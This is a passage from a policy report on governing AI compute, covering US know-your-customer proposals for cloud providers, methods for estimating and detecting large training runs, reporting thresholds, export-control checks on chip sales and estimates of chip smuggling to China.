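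BIS estimated that each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost about $39. It assumed that a provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts requiring a check each year. That range seems low for the four companies that BIS said dominate the market. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million at the same rate, though it would presumably automate much of the work. BIS also counted only new accounts in its estimate for checks, although the draft applied to existing customers too. BIS said it lacked the data to put a precise value on the benefits.

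### The objections and the fate of the proposal

Many comments from 2021 supported record keeping, but most respondents worried about the cost. Some asked for flexible checks in proportion to risk, and BIS largely agreed. Others warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. BIS answered that before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consider whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage.

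The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the 2024 draft, which it said had "a number of fatal flaws". It predicted harm to a wide range of internet companies, to users' privacy and ultimately to national security. The association has an interest in opposing the rule because its members would bear the costs, but the draft's breadth lends some support to the claim that it would harm a wide range of companies.

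The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, supported the aim of preventing malicious use but objected to the amount of data collected and how long it would be stored. It also argued that US privacy law forbids some of the disclosures in the AI reports. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* points out that a provider cannot separate foreign customers from American ones without asking Americans for evidence as well. BIS had written that providers need not verify American customers' identities, but it also expected "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, so a careful provider would probably ask for documents.

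Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024. BIS does not seem to have published a final rule, which is where an agency normally answers comments. As of December 2026 the proposal was apparently still pending, neither in force nor formally withdrawn. The evidence for this is thin. An unofficial tracker of Federal Register documents listed no final rule alongside the proposal in February 2026, and no later BIS announcement has been found.

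When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction behind the reseller checks and the AI reports. He did not cancel the separate 2021 order, so BIS could still return to the identity checks on direct customers. The remote access rule has added a narrower check through export control. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), hardware suppliers must ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres include covered companies.

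### A scheme for the largest customers only

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published three months before the BIS draft, proposed a much narrower check. The US government would set a compute threshold to capture the development of high-risk frontier models without affecting other developers. Cloud providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time, design the scheme with the industry, and build the staff and expertise to run it. It would also encourage other countries to adopt similar rules.

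BIS selected customers by nationality, whereas Egan and Heim would select them by how much computing power they use. Scale is the better filter for AI oversight because it excludes a student with one small server and includes any customer, American or foreign, that can train a leading model. It would be almost useless for BIS's original purpose, since a hacker can do great damage from a server far below any threshold set for AI oversight.

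A scheme based on scale still needs some information about smaller customers. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 chips and three companies with the same owner rent 4,000 each. The provider will notice that they exceed the threshold together only if it knows who owns them. Customers also grow, so a company that passed a brief check when it rented ten chips would need a fuller one before it rented 10,000. A workable scheme would probably combine a light ownership check for business customers with a thorough investigation of the few that approach the threshold.

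The two approaches also differ in how much judgment they require from the provider. A provider can check its records to see whether a customer has rented more than 10,000 chips, but deciding whether the customer is "high-risk" is partly a matter of opinion. Banks have decades of experience with the consequences of laws that require this kind of judgment.

### What banks report

US banks send the government two main types of report on money laundering. They must file the first for any cash transaction above $10,000, and an inspector can check afterwards whether they did. Criminals responded by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, a practice called "smurfing". So in 1996 the government introduced the second, the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it finds a transaction suspicious. The government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn a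 fixed rule and avoid it.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, studied how banks respond to this duty. A bank can be fined for failing to report a payment that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. By the mid-2000s, the fines and settlements included $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank. If fines are high enough, a bank will protect itself by reporting payments it considers only slightly suspicious. Investigators then receive more reports but have less idea which ones matter. In the extreme case, the bank reports every payment, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported none.

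The argument depends on three assumptions: the bank can never be certain that a payment is innocent, a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, and nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious the payment looked at the time. The government therefore sees only whether the bank filed a report.

In a simplified version of the model, 10 out of 1,000 payments are money laundering. The bank's monitoring system is 90% accurate, so it correctly flags 9 of the 10 criminal payments and mistakenly flags 99 of the 990 innocent ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged payments, or 8.3%, are criminal. Of the 892 payments that aren't flagged, one is criminal, or about 0.1%.

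The bank reports a payment when the expected fine for keeping quiet exceeds the cost of a report:

*b* × *q* × *F* > *c*

Here *b* is the chance that the payment is criminal, *q* is the chance that the authorities would discover an unreported crime, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of a report. Suppose a report costs $50 and investigators have time to examine 100 payments, which they pick at random from those the bank reports.

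| Fine | Chance of discovery | Fee per report | Payments reported | Crimes found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | None | 0 | No reports to examine |
| $100,000 | 10% | None | 108 | About 8 |
| $1 million | 10% | None | 1,000 | 1 |
| $1 million | 10% | $100 | 108 | About 8 |
| $100,000 | 50% | None | 1,000 | 1 |

If the fine is $100,000, a bank that doesn't report an unflagged payment faces an expected fine of about $11. A report costs $50, so the bank doesn't file one. If the fine is $1 million, the expected fine rises to $112 and the bank reports all 1,000 payments. Investigators who pick 100 of them at random will find one crime on average, compared with about eight under the smaller fine.

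Takáts suggests lower fines, possibly combined with a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee raises the total cost of a report to $150, and the bank again reports only flagged payments. His least intuitive conclusion, illustrated in the last row of the table, is that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. When a crime matters more, the government investigates harder, and the bank is more likely to be fined for payments it didn't report, so a fine that worked well before can now lead it to report everything.

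The real-world evidence is mixed. Takáts notes that in the decade before he wrote, American fines and the number of reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. This fits the model, but prosecutions could also have fallen for other reasons. Governments had hoped to reduce excessive reporting by letting banks assess risk for themselves. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that the number of reports instead rose and their quality fell in most of the countries they compared, though not in the Netherlands. More than a decade later, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still described useless reports as a crucial shortcoming that anti-money-laundering systems need to address.

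Italian data are more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential records of inspections and bank reports to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to poor-quality reports. This suggests that more reporting does not always mean less information, and that inspections may avoid some of the side effects of very large fines.

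### Where compute differs from money

Takáts's problem arises when companies report their suspicions to the government. The BIS proposal would mainly have required providers to verify customers and keep records. As with the rule on large cash transactions, an inspector could check whether a provider had complied. Excessive identity checks would annoy customers but would not flood the government with reports. That risk would have grown if BIS had also required providers to report red flags to it, an idea on which it invited comments.

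The harm from excessive reporting also depends on the number of customers. If a provider has 40 customers large enough to train a leading model and reports all of them out of caution, a regulator that can investigate 100 cases a year can still examine every one. The extra reports would waste some time but would not hide the important ones. The broad BIS proposal seems closer to banking in scale. Under the agency's assumptions, providers would have checked between 2,000 and 1.8 million new accounts a year, and reports on even a small share of the higher number could overwhelm the officials who had to read them.

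Large contracts also make thorough checks affordable. A provider could spend $50,000, or 0.05% of the contract's value, investigating the owners of a company that wanted to rent $100 million of computing power. A bank cannot investigate an ordinary transfer nearly as thoroughly. Cloud providers also have longer to act, since a large training run takes weeks or months, while a payment may take seconds.

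But a large contract gives the provider a strong reason not to report its customer. If the $100 million contract brings in $20 million of profit and a report creates a 10% chance of losing the customer, the expected cost of reporting is $2 million, not $50. Under the BIS draft, the maximum civil penalty could reach $200 million if the whole contract counted as the transaction. Even so, with the earlier figures of an 8.3% chance of wrongdoing and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only about $1.7 million. The provider would therefore save money by not reporting a customer it had good reason to suspect.

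Fines high enough to cause too many reports in banking could therefore be too low to produce any in this part of the cloud business. Keeping reports confidential would help, because the customer would be less likely to leave. A fixed reporting threshold would help more, because the provider would have to report every customer above it, so no customer could take the report as an accusation.

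## Measuring and reporting large training runs

To apply a fixed reporting threshold, a cloud provider has to estimate how many operations a customer's chips have performed. For a training run, the estimate is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The chip's specification sheet lists its peak speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is less than one because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its billing records.

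### From chips to operations

Suppose a customer trains a model on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so together they perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 292 days.

These figures assume 16-bit numbers. A threshold that counts operations does not adjust for bit length, unlike the export-control measure TPP, so a developer using 8-bit numbers crosses it in about half the time.

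| Number format | Utilisation | Days to 10^26 FLOP with 100,000 chips | Days with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 39 | 390 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 29 | 292 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 23 | 234 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 19 | 195 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 15 | 146 |
| 8-bit | 50% | 12 | 117 |

A provider that knew neither the number format nor the utilisation could misestimate the computation used in a training run by a factor of more than three. It can narrow the range by taking measurements from the hardware. Counters inside each chip record how many instructions it has executed, and the provider can also measure the flow of data to the chip's memory. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues call an estimate from hardware measurements "empirical" and one from billing data "theoretical".

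Even a careful theoretical estimate can be misleading. Heim and colleagues illustrate the 10^26-operation threshold with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations for that run, which would cross the threshold after 57 days.

The developer can also calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations. A provider cannot see either number, but it can ask the developer for both and compare the result with its own estimate. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation,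 such as failed runs or unrelated experiments.

The provider's figure for a customer's total computation is a ceiling on the size of any one training run. In 29 days, the 100,000 chips could train one model with 10^26 operations, train ten models with 10^25 each, or only answer chatbot users' questions. A provider can rule out every customer whose total is below the threshold, even if it doesn't know what the chips did. For the few customers above the threshold, the provider needs more evidence to determine whether any single run exceeded it.

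### Runs split across providers

A customer could also split the run across four cloud providers, renting 25,000 chips from each for 29 days. Each provider would then record only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. A provider would record enough operations to reach the threshold only if the customer used its chips for 117 days.

The customer could instead rent 100,000 chips from each provider in turn for about a week, saving the partly trained model and moving it each time. This is technically easier because the computation hardly changes. Four groups of chips working at once would normally have to exchange large updates after every training step, although researchers have trained small models with much less communication.

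Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid a report. They propose that each provider flag workloads at around 10^24 operations, well below the legal threshold, and report them to a central body that adds up each customer's total. In the example with 25,000 chips, a provider would flag the customer after about 28 hours. To stay below 10^24, the customer would have to divide the run into more than a hundred pieces, each under a different name. The central body could use code numbers instead of customers' names, as long as every provider used the same code for the same customer.

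Seferis and Fist would also flag customers whose chips exceed a certain combined speed. They would set the limit so low that a customer below it would need at least three or four years to train a leading model, by which time other developers would have overtaken it. A run of 10^26 operations over three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, which some 2,700 H100s can deliver at 40% utilisation. That is less than 0.2% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so the central body would receive reports on many companies that are far from the frontier.

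The method catches a split run only if every provider involved reports and the identity checks link the accounts to the same owner. If a developer did half the training on its own chips, or in a country that required no reports, the run would look half its true size. Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions about what providers can record and have not tried the method on real customer data. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a leading training run, which the growth of neoclouds makes less certain.

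### Telling training from other work

Seferis and Fist sort workloads by three measures: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. They classify a workload as training if it exceeds the limits on all three measures, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only some. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. A customer can add fake activity to disguise a run, but cannot reduce the number of operations the training needs. However, running a popular chatbot can also exceed all three limits. The test identifies customers that could train a large model, and the provider needs other signals to find out whether they are doing so.

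Training repeats a distinctive cycle. The chips process a batch of data (the forward step), work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward step), exchange their results and update the parameters. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward step. Because all the chips go through the cycle together, their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, roughly once a second. Running a finished model, known as *inference*, needs only the forward step, and users' requests arrive at irregular times.

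A provider can see several signs of this rhythm without reading a customer's code or data. The table draws on Heim and colleagues' survey of providers' data.

| Signal | Does the provider already have it? | What would suggest a large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | Tens of thousands of connected chips, rented for weeks |
| Power draw | Yes, for maintenance | A high, regular load |
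| Traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Repeated exchanges in a fixed pattern |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Yes, and some providers bill for it | Very little, whereas a public chatbot has a constant flow |
| Use of each chip's processor and memory | Only some providers | Heavy, fairly constant use |

Customers can hardly falsify the billing data. They can alter the other signals by changing how their software runs, but this would probably slow the software somewhat.

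Training and inference draw power differently, which affects how data-centre engineers plan power supplies. An earlier study summarised in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training left only about 3% spare power capacity that operators could safely assign to extra servers, because the machines reach their peaks together, while inference left about 21%. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady industrial load when measured by the hour, with thousands of chips near full power for days or months.

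### How accurate the tests are

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether basic readings from the chips are enough to detect training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including training, inference, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings the chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. A program trained on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and mistook about 3% of other work for training.

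Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider has 500 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari found, it would flag all or nearly all of the 20 and wrongly flag about 15 others. It could resolve those 15 cases by asking the customers before it reported anyone.

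Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own program with 20 families of disguise. They tested it on each family after training it on the others. It still detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips. Its worst results, between 43% and 87%, came from single-chip disguises designed by someone who had studied how the program worked.

The chip readings are only useful if nobody has tampered with them. A customer renting machines normally has no control over the provider's monitoring system, but a company that owns its chips could send false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The four disguises they tried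 reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

In both experiments, the hardest case to detect was inference mixed with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of added parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp detected between 48% and 88% of it at first, and at least 98% after adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the parameters update. Mixing LoRA with inference could help someone hide changes to an existing model, but it would be less useful for hiding the training of a leading model from scratch, which requires adjusting all the parameters.

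Because a sensor on every cable would be impractical in a large data centre, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the use of a single meter for a whole facility. The rhythm of training drifts as some chips overheat or slow down, so the paper adapts a sonar method for tracking drifting signals. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter would need to take only two readings a second.

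At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a data centre that did no training would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's results before raising an alarm, which brought the intended false-alarm rate down to 0.1% a day. The most effective disguise they tested, which varied the amount of work between updates, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still detected 87% of the disguised runs.

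In a small experiment, that disguise also meant the developer needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If the same held for a leading model, a run of 10^26 operations would grow to almost 2 × 10^26, and the extra chip-hours would appear on the provider's bill. Hiding the type of work would therefore make the amount easier to notice. A customer could instead smooth its power use with batteries, which cost money but would disguise the work without adding chip-hours. The meter's operator would then have to place it between the batteries and the chips.

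None of these experiments resembles a real run on 100,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Kimpson and colleagues relied on simulated power data because data-centre owners keep their measurements confidential. Given these results, a provider can probably recognise conventional training, but nobody has published the error rate for a commercial cloud with thousands of customers.

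### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

The experiments also leave out *reinforcement learning*, an increasingly important way of training. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. A developer can produce them on separate machines, where the power use and network traffic may look like those of an ordinary chatbot.

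Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their 867 training runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only fine-tuning on prepared data. The closest evidence comes from training runs disguised by mixing in inference. Rahman and Tajdari's original program recognised only 52% to 60% of these, but after it was trained on other disguises it recognised between 87% and 100%. This suggests that a provider could learn to detect reinforcement learning when its training and inference share the same chips, but offers little evidence about cases where they run on separate machines.

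Inference can also resemble conventional training. A company that uses a model to process millions of documents overnight can keep all its chips busy in a regular cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that this might trigger their detector. Companies also use more computing to let models reason for longer before answering, so a very large workload is no longer strong evidence of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary".

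The measured size of a training run also depends on which operations are counted. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to generate attempts and 1 × 10^25 to update the model. The total is 10^26, but a rule that counted only the updates would put the run at a tenth of that. A law can specify which operations count, although the provider would still struggle to separate them. It would be simpler to make the provider report every customer whose total use exceeded a high threshold, whatever the chips were doing, and let the agency ask the customer for a breakdown. The agency would receive some reports about popular chatbots, but few companies operate at that scale.

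### Federal reporting thresholds and proposals

The US government has tried three times to require reports on large-scale AI computing. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters. BIS then proposed two rules in 2024.

| Measure | Who would report | What would trigger a report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers and cluster owners | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if mainly on biological sequence data; a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second with connections above 100 gigabits per second | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
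| BIS proposal of January 2024 | Cloud providers, including on behalf of foreign resellers | A foreign customer's training of a large model that could assist hacking | No final rule found |
| BIS proposal of September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second with connections above 300 gigabits per second, planned within six months | No final rule found |

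The order's two main thresholds were poorly matched, because a developer could have to report a model even though the owner of the cluster that trained it did not have to report the cluster. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. The 60,000 chips in the example by Heim and colleagues would fall well below that, but could train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold in two months. At 8-bit speed, however, about 50,000 chips would reach the cluster threshold, so the owner would have had to report the cluster too.

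The January 2024 proposal would have required a cloud provider to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about the run. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model from theft.

Under the September 2024 proposal, BIS would have asked American developers and cluster owners every quarter about matters such as their training plans, security and safety tests. A cloud provider with a large enough cluster would have reported the cluster, but not what each customer did with it. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule before the revocation or since.

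Neither proposal would have required cloud providers to confirm American developers' reports. The January proposal covered only foreign customers, and the September proposal relied on developers' own accounts. Heim and colleagues had recommended that providers also keep records on American developers, so that officials could compare those records with the developers' reports.

In June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share the results with the government. Even with the remote access rule, cloud providers appear to have no general federal duty to report large training runs as of December 2026.

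### What an agency could do with the reports

An agency could compare providers' reports with developers' public filings. If a provider reported a customer that had used 2 × 10^26 operations and no developer had published a safety framework for a model trained on that scale, officials would know which customer to ask. They could also combine reports from several providers to find training runs split between them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, suggests a further use for data on customers below the threshold. A country short of chips might rent foreign ones for many smaller tasks and keep its own free for training. The combined figures might reveal this pattern even though no single rental would look important.

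Reports can also affect whether to cut a customer off. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one argument for leaving foreign access to American clouds unregulated, which is that it gives the US government "a window into the activities of Chinese tech companies". But CNAS says the government cannot see what happens on commercial clouds. Without a reporting duty, it is mainly the cloud provider that can see this activity, and officials have to know enough to request the right records.

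The agency would need engineers who could check a provider's estimate, analysts who could trace companies with a common owner, and investigators with legal power to demand answers. It would also need secure systems, because the combined reports would show where and when the leading developers train their models.

The number of staff the agency needs depends mostly on the threshold. Suppose 40 customers a year exceed 10^26 operations and each case takes one person four weeks. That is 160 weeks of work a year, enough for three to four full-time employees. If a lower threshold brought in 1,000 customers and each took two days, the agency would need about nine more. These are small numbers for a government department, but the people best qualified to examine a cluster of 100,000 chips can probably earn much more at the companies that run such clusters.

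The agency would also have to work quickly. In the 29-day run on 100,000 chips, a report that arrived 15 days after the start would leave officials two weeks to respond. With 500,000 chips at the same utilisation, the run would take six days and end before the report was due. To intervene during training, the agency would need notice when the customer reserved the chips.

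## What chip sellers must check before and after a sale

A data centre has to buy its chips before anyone can reserve them, so the sale is an even earlier chance to find out who will use them. US export law makes the seller responsible for the first checks. In many sales these have been the only checks, because the seller needed no licence and BIS never reviewed the sale.

### From order to delivery

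Suppose a data-centre company in Japan orders 500 servers, each containing eight Nvidia H200 chips, from an American server maker. At an assumed price of $400,000 per server, the order is worth $200 million.

The server maker first classifies the goods. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list advanced AI chips in entry 3A090 and computers containing them in entry 4A090. The strictest part of 3A090 starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the controls clearly cover servers that contain it.

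Next, the server maker must check the buyer. Most companies in Japan can receive such servers without a licence, but under the headquarters test of October 2023, a Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot. The server maker therefore has to trace the buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent.

The seller also checks everyone involved in the sale against government lists. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, described two of them to the US Senate. The Entity List names companies whose activities conflict with US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. The Unverified List names companies whose legitimacy officials could not confirm during an end-use check, an inspection of how a buyer uses controlled goods. Sellers can still deal with an unverified company, but they must keep more records and cannot use some licence exceptions.

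The server maker then looks for red flags. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists several specific to AI chips, including a customer that began buying them only after the first controls in October 2022, one that will not say who will use them, and a data centre without enough power or cooling. The last is fairly easy to check. If each server draws about 10 kilowatts, the Japanese company needs 5 megawatts, not counting cooling. A building with a 2-megawatt connection could not run them all, and the seller would have to ask where the rest were going.

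When a red flag appears, the seller must investigate the end use, the end user and the final destination, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explains in a rule for chip manufacturers. If the investigation does not resolve the red flag, the seller should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, or it can turn down the order.

BIS reviews some licence applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them. Whether or not a sale needs a licence, the seller must keep records of the sale for five years, so an inspector can see what the seller asked and what the buyer answered.

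After delivery, the seller has no general duty to find out where the servers are, although the proposed Chip Security Act would change that. But it must act on what it learns. If it discovers that the Japanese company sent the servers to China unlawfully, it must not repair them or supply spare parts, because the EAR forbid anyone from servicing goods they know were exported illegally. It would also have to treat the buyer's next order as suspect.

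### Knowledge and penalties

Evidence that a buyer plans to break the law is usually indirect. For example, the buyer may refuse a site visit, ask for delivery to a freight company and give vague answers about its tenants. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but together they may show a high probability of diversion, which is enough for "knowledge" under the EAR. BIS can generally treat what employees know as the company's knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by keeping such facts within its sales department.

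BIS can also impose a civil penalty on a seller that ships without a required licence, even if the seller believed it did not need one. The maximum is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

For the $200 million order, the maximum civil penalty is $400 million. If the server maker made $20 million profit on the sale, a 5% chance of paying the maximum would cancel the gain. But sellers can expect to pay less than the maximum, particularly if they report their own violations.

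The German company Bosch did so after two subsidiaries supplied Huawei with sensors and software without the required licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a penalty of $36,184,680 and said Bosch had had "several opportunities to avoid these violations". The Justice Department declined to prosecute, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

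BIS can also bar a company from exporting. According to Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials*, the equipment maker's settlement includes a suspended three-year export ban, which BIS can activate if the company misses a payment or breaks its compliance promises. A large exporter may fear such a ban more than the fine. Neither case involved AI chips, but both show how BIS treats big companies, whose reputation and business give them much more to lose than a front company with few assets.

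### What foundries must check

A foundry such as TSMC makes chips that its customers design, and a customer may misstate how fast its chip is. If the foundry believes the false specification, it may unknowingly make a controlled chip for a forbidden buyer.

BIS tried to deal with this in October 2023 by giving foundries a red flag they could check. A chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. But BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a faster product. Some contracts stopped foundries from analysing the design files.

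The January 2025 rule reversed the default by requiring a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. A transaction was exempt if BIS had approved the designer or the company that packages and tests the chip, or if the designer met set criteria. Until 13 April 2026, a designer headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries could meet the criteria if it had no Chinese parent and agreed to give the foundry information, which the foundry then reported to BIS. After that date, the designer also had to apply for approval, and its temporary status lasted 180 days. The remote access rule changed some of these arrangements in November 2026.

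The rule suits foundries because they can verify the facts it depends on. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it uses, and it can ask the packaging company for the total number of transistors. The foundry also has less need to judge a customer's honesty, although BIS has to do more work to decide which designers to trust. The rule does not help when an honest designer sells chips to a dishonest buyer.

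### H200 sales to China

BIS relaxed the controls on some sales in January 2026, but attached more conditions than it had for any earlier sale of AI chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips no more powerful than roughly the Nvidia H200. It applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, the seller must meet the following conditions.

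| Subject | What the seller must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| Speed | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory confirms the chips' specifications before each shipment |
| Supply | The sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American users |
| Volume | The total TPP sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of the TPP sold for use in the United States, for the same product |
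| Use | No military or weapons use, including through remote access |
| Remote users | The buyer's KYC procedures, and a list of planned cloud customers from China and seven other places |
| Models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission |
| Site | A description of the buyer's physical security |

The seven other places are Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The list must also include customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent companies are headquartered in any of the eight.

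The volume cap is based on sales since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance would grow with every sale for US use, so a popular chip could reach China in very large numbers.

The seller can prove some conditions more easily than others. It has its own sales figures, and the laboratory can test a sample from each batch, but the seller depends largely on the Chinese buyer for information about KYC procedures and remote users. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of each certification, but the rule does not specify how BIS would check who logs in to a data centre in China.

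The condition on model weights (parameters) is unusually broad because it applies to what customers make with the chips. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition could require a customer to get BIS's permission before publishing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s, but the rule does not mention public release.

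BIS expected the new policy to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems far too low for a file with sales data, a security description and a list of remote users.

### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A company in Beijing could therefore get case-by-case review for an order of H200s, while its subsidiary in Japan would probably be refused the same chips.

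Some sellers were unsure whether the subsidiary needed a licence. In January 2025, BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and moved the existing headquarters test to a different part of the EAR. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that BIS then received questions about whether the headquarters test still applied to the most advanced chips.

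BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy had never covered companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also said that "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide".

The guidance shows that BIS left an important question open for a year and that some sellers were uncertain enough to ask about it. BIS also probably thought that some data-centre operators might hold chips sold without a required licence, since its reassurance to them would otherwise make little sense. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, treats the guidance as a sign that American firms had illegally sold chips to Chinese companies abroad, but the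 guidance does not show that such sales took place.

### How many chips reach China illegally

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by CNAS, gives the best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Using public evidence and a probabilistic model, it puts the number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s and one developer somehow had them in a single cluster, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

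The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. CNAS also relies partly on indirect evidence, citing China's history of acquiring restricted American technology and the advantages of American chips over those that Chinese companies can buy legally. These are good reasons to expect smuggling, but they don't show how much occurs.

In an earlier study, CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to bring in hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or plausibly the low thousands. It warned that organised networks could replace the small traders then operating. The much higher estimate for 2024 fits that warning, though some of the increase may reflect better information.

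Epoch AI has since made its own estimate and names two major sources of uncertainty: the amount of undetected smuggling and the share of diverted or missing chips that reach China. The second could make an estimate too high, because a chip that leaves its declared destination may end up in a third country. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

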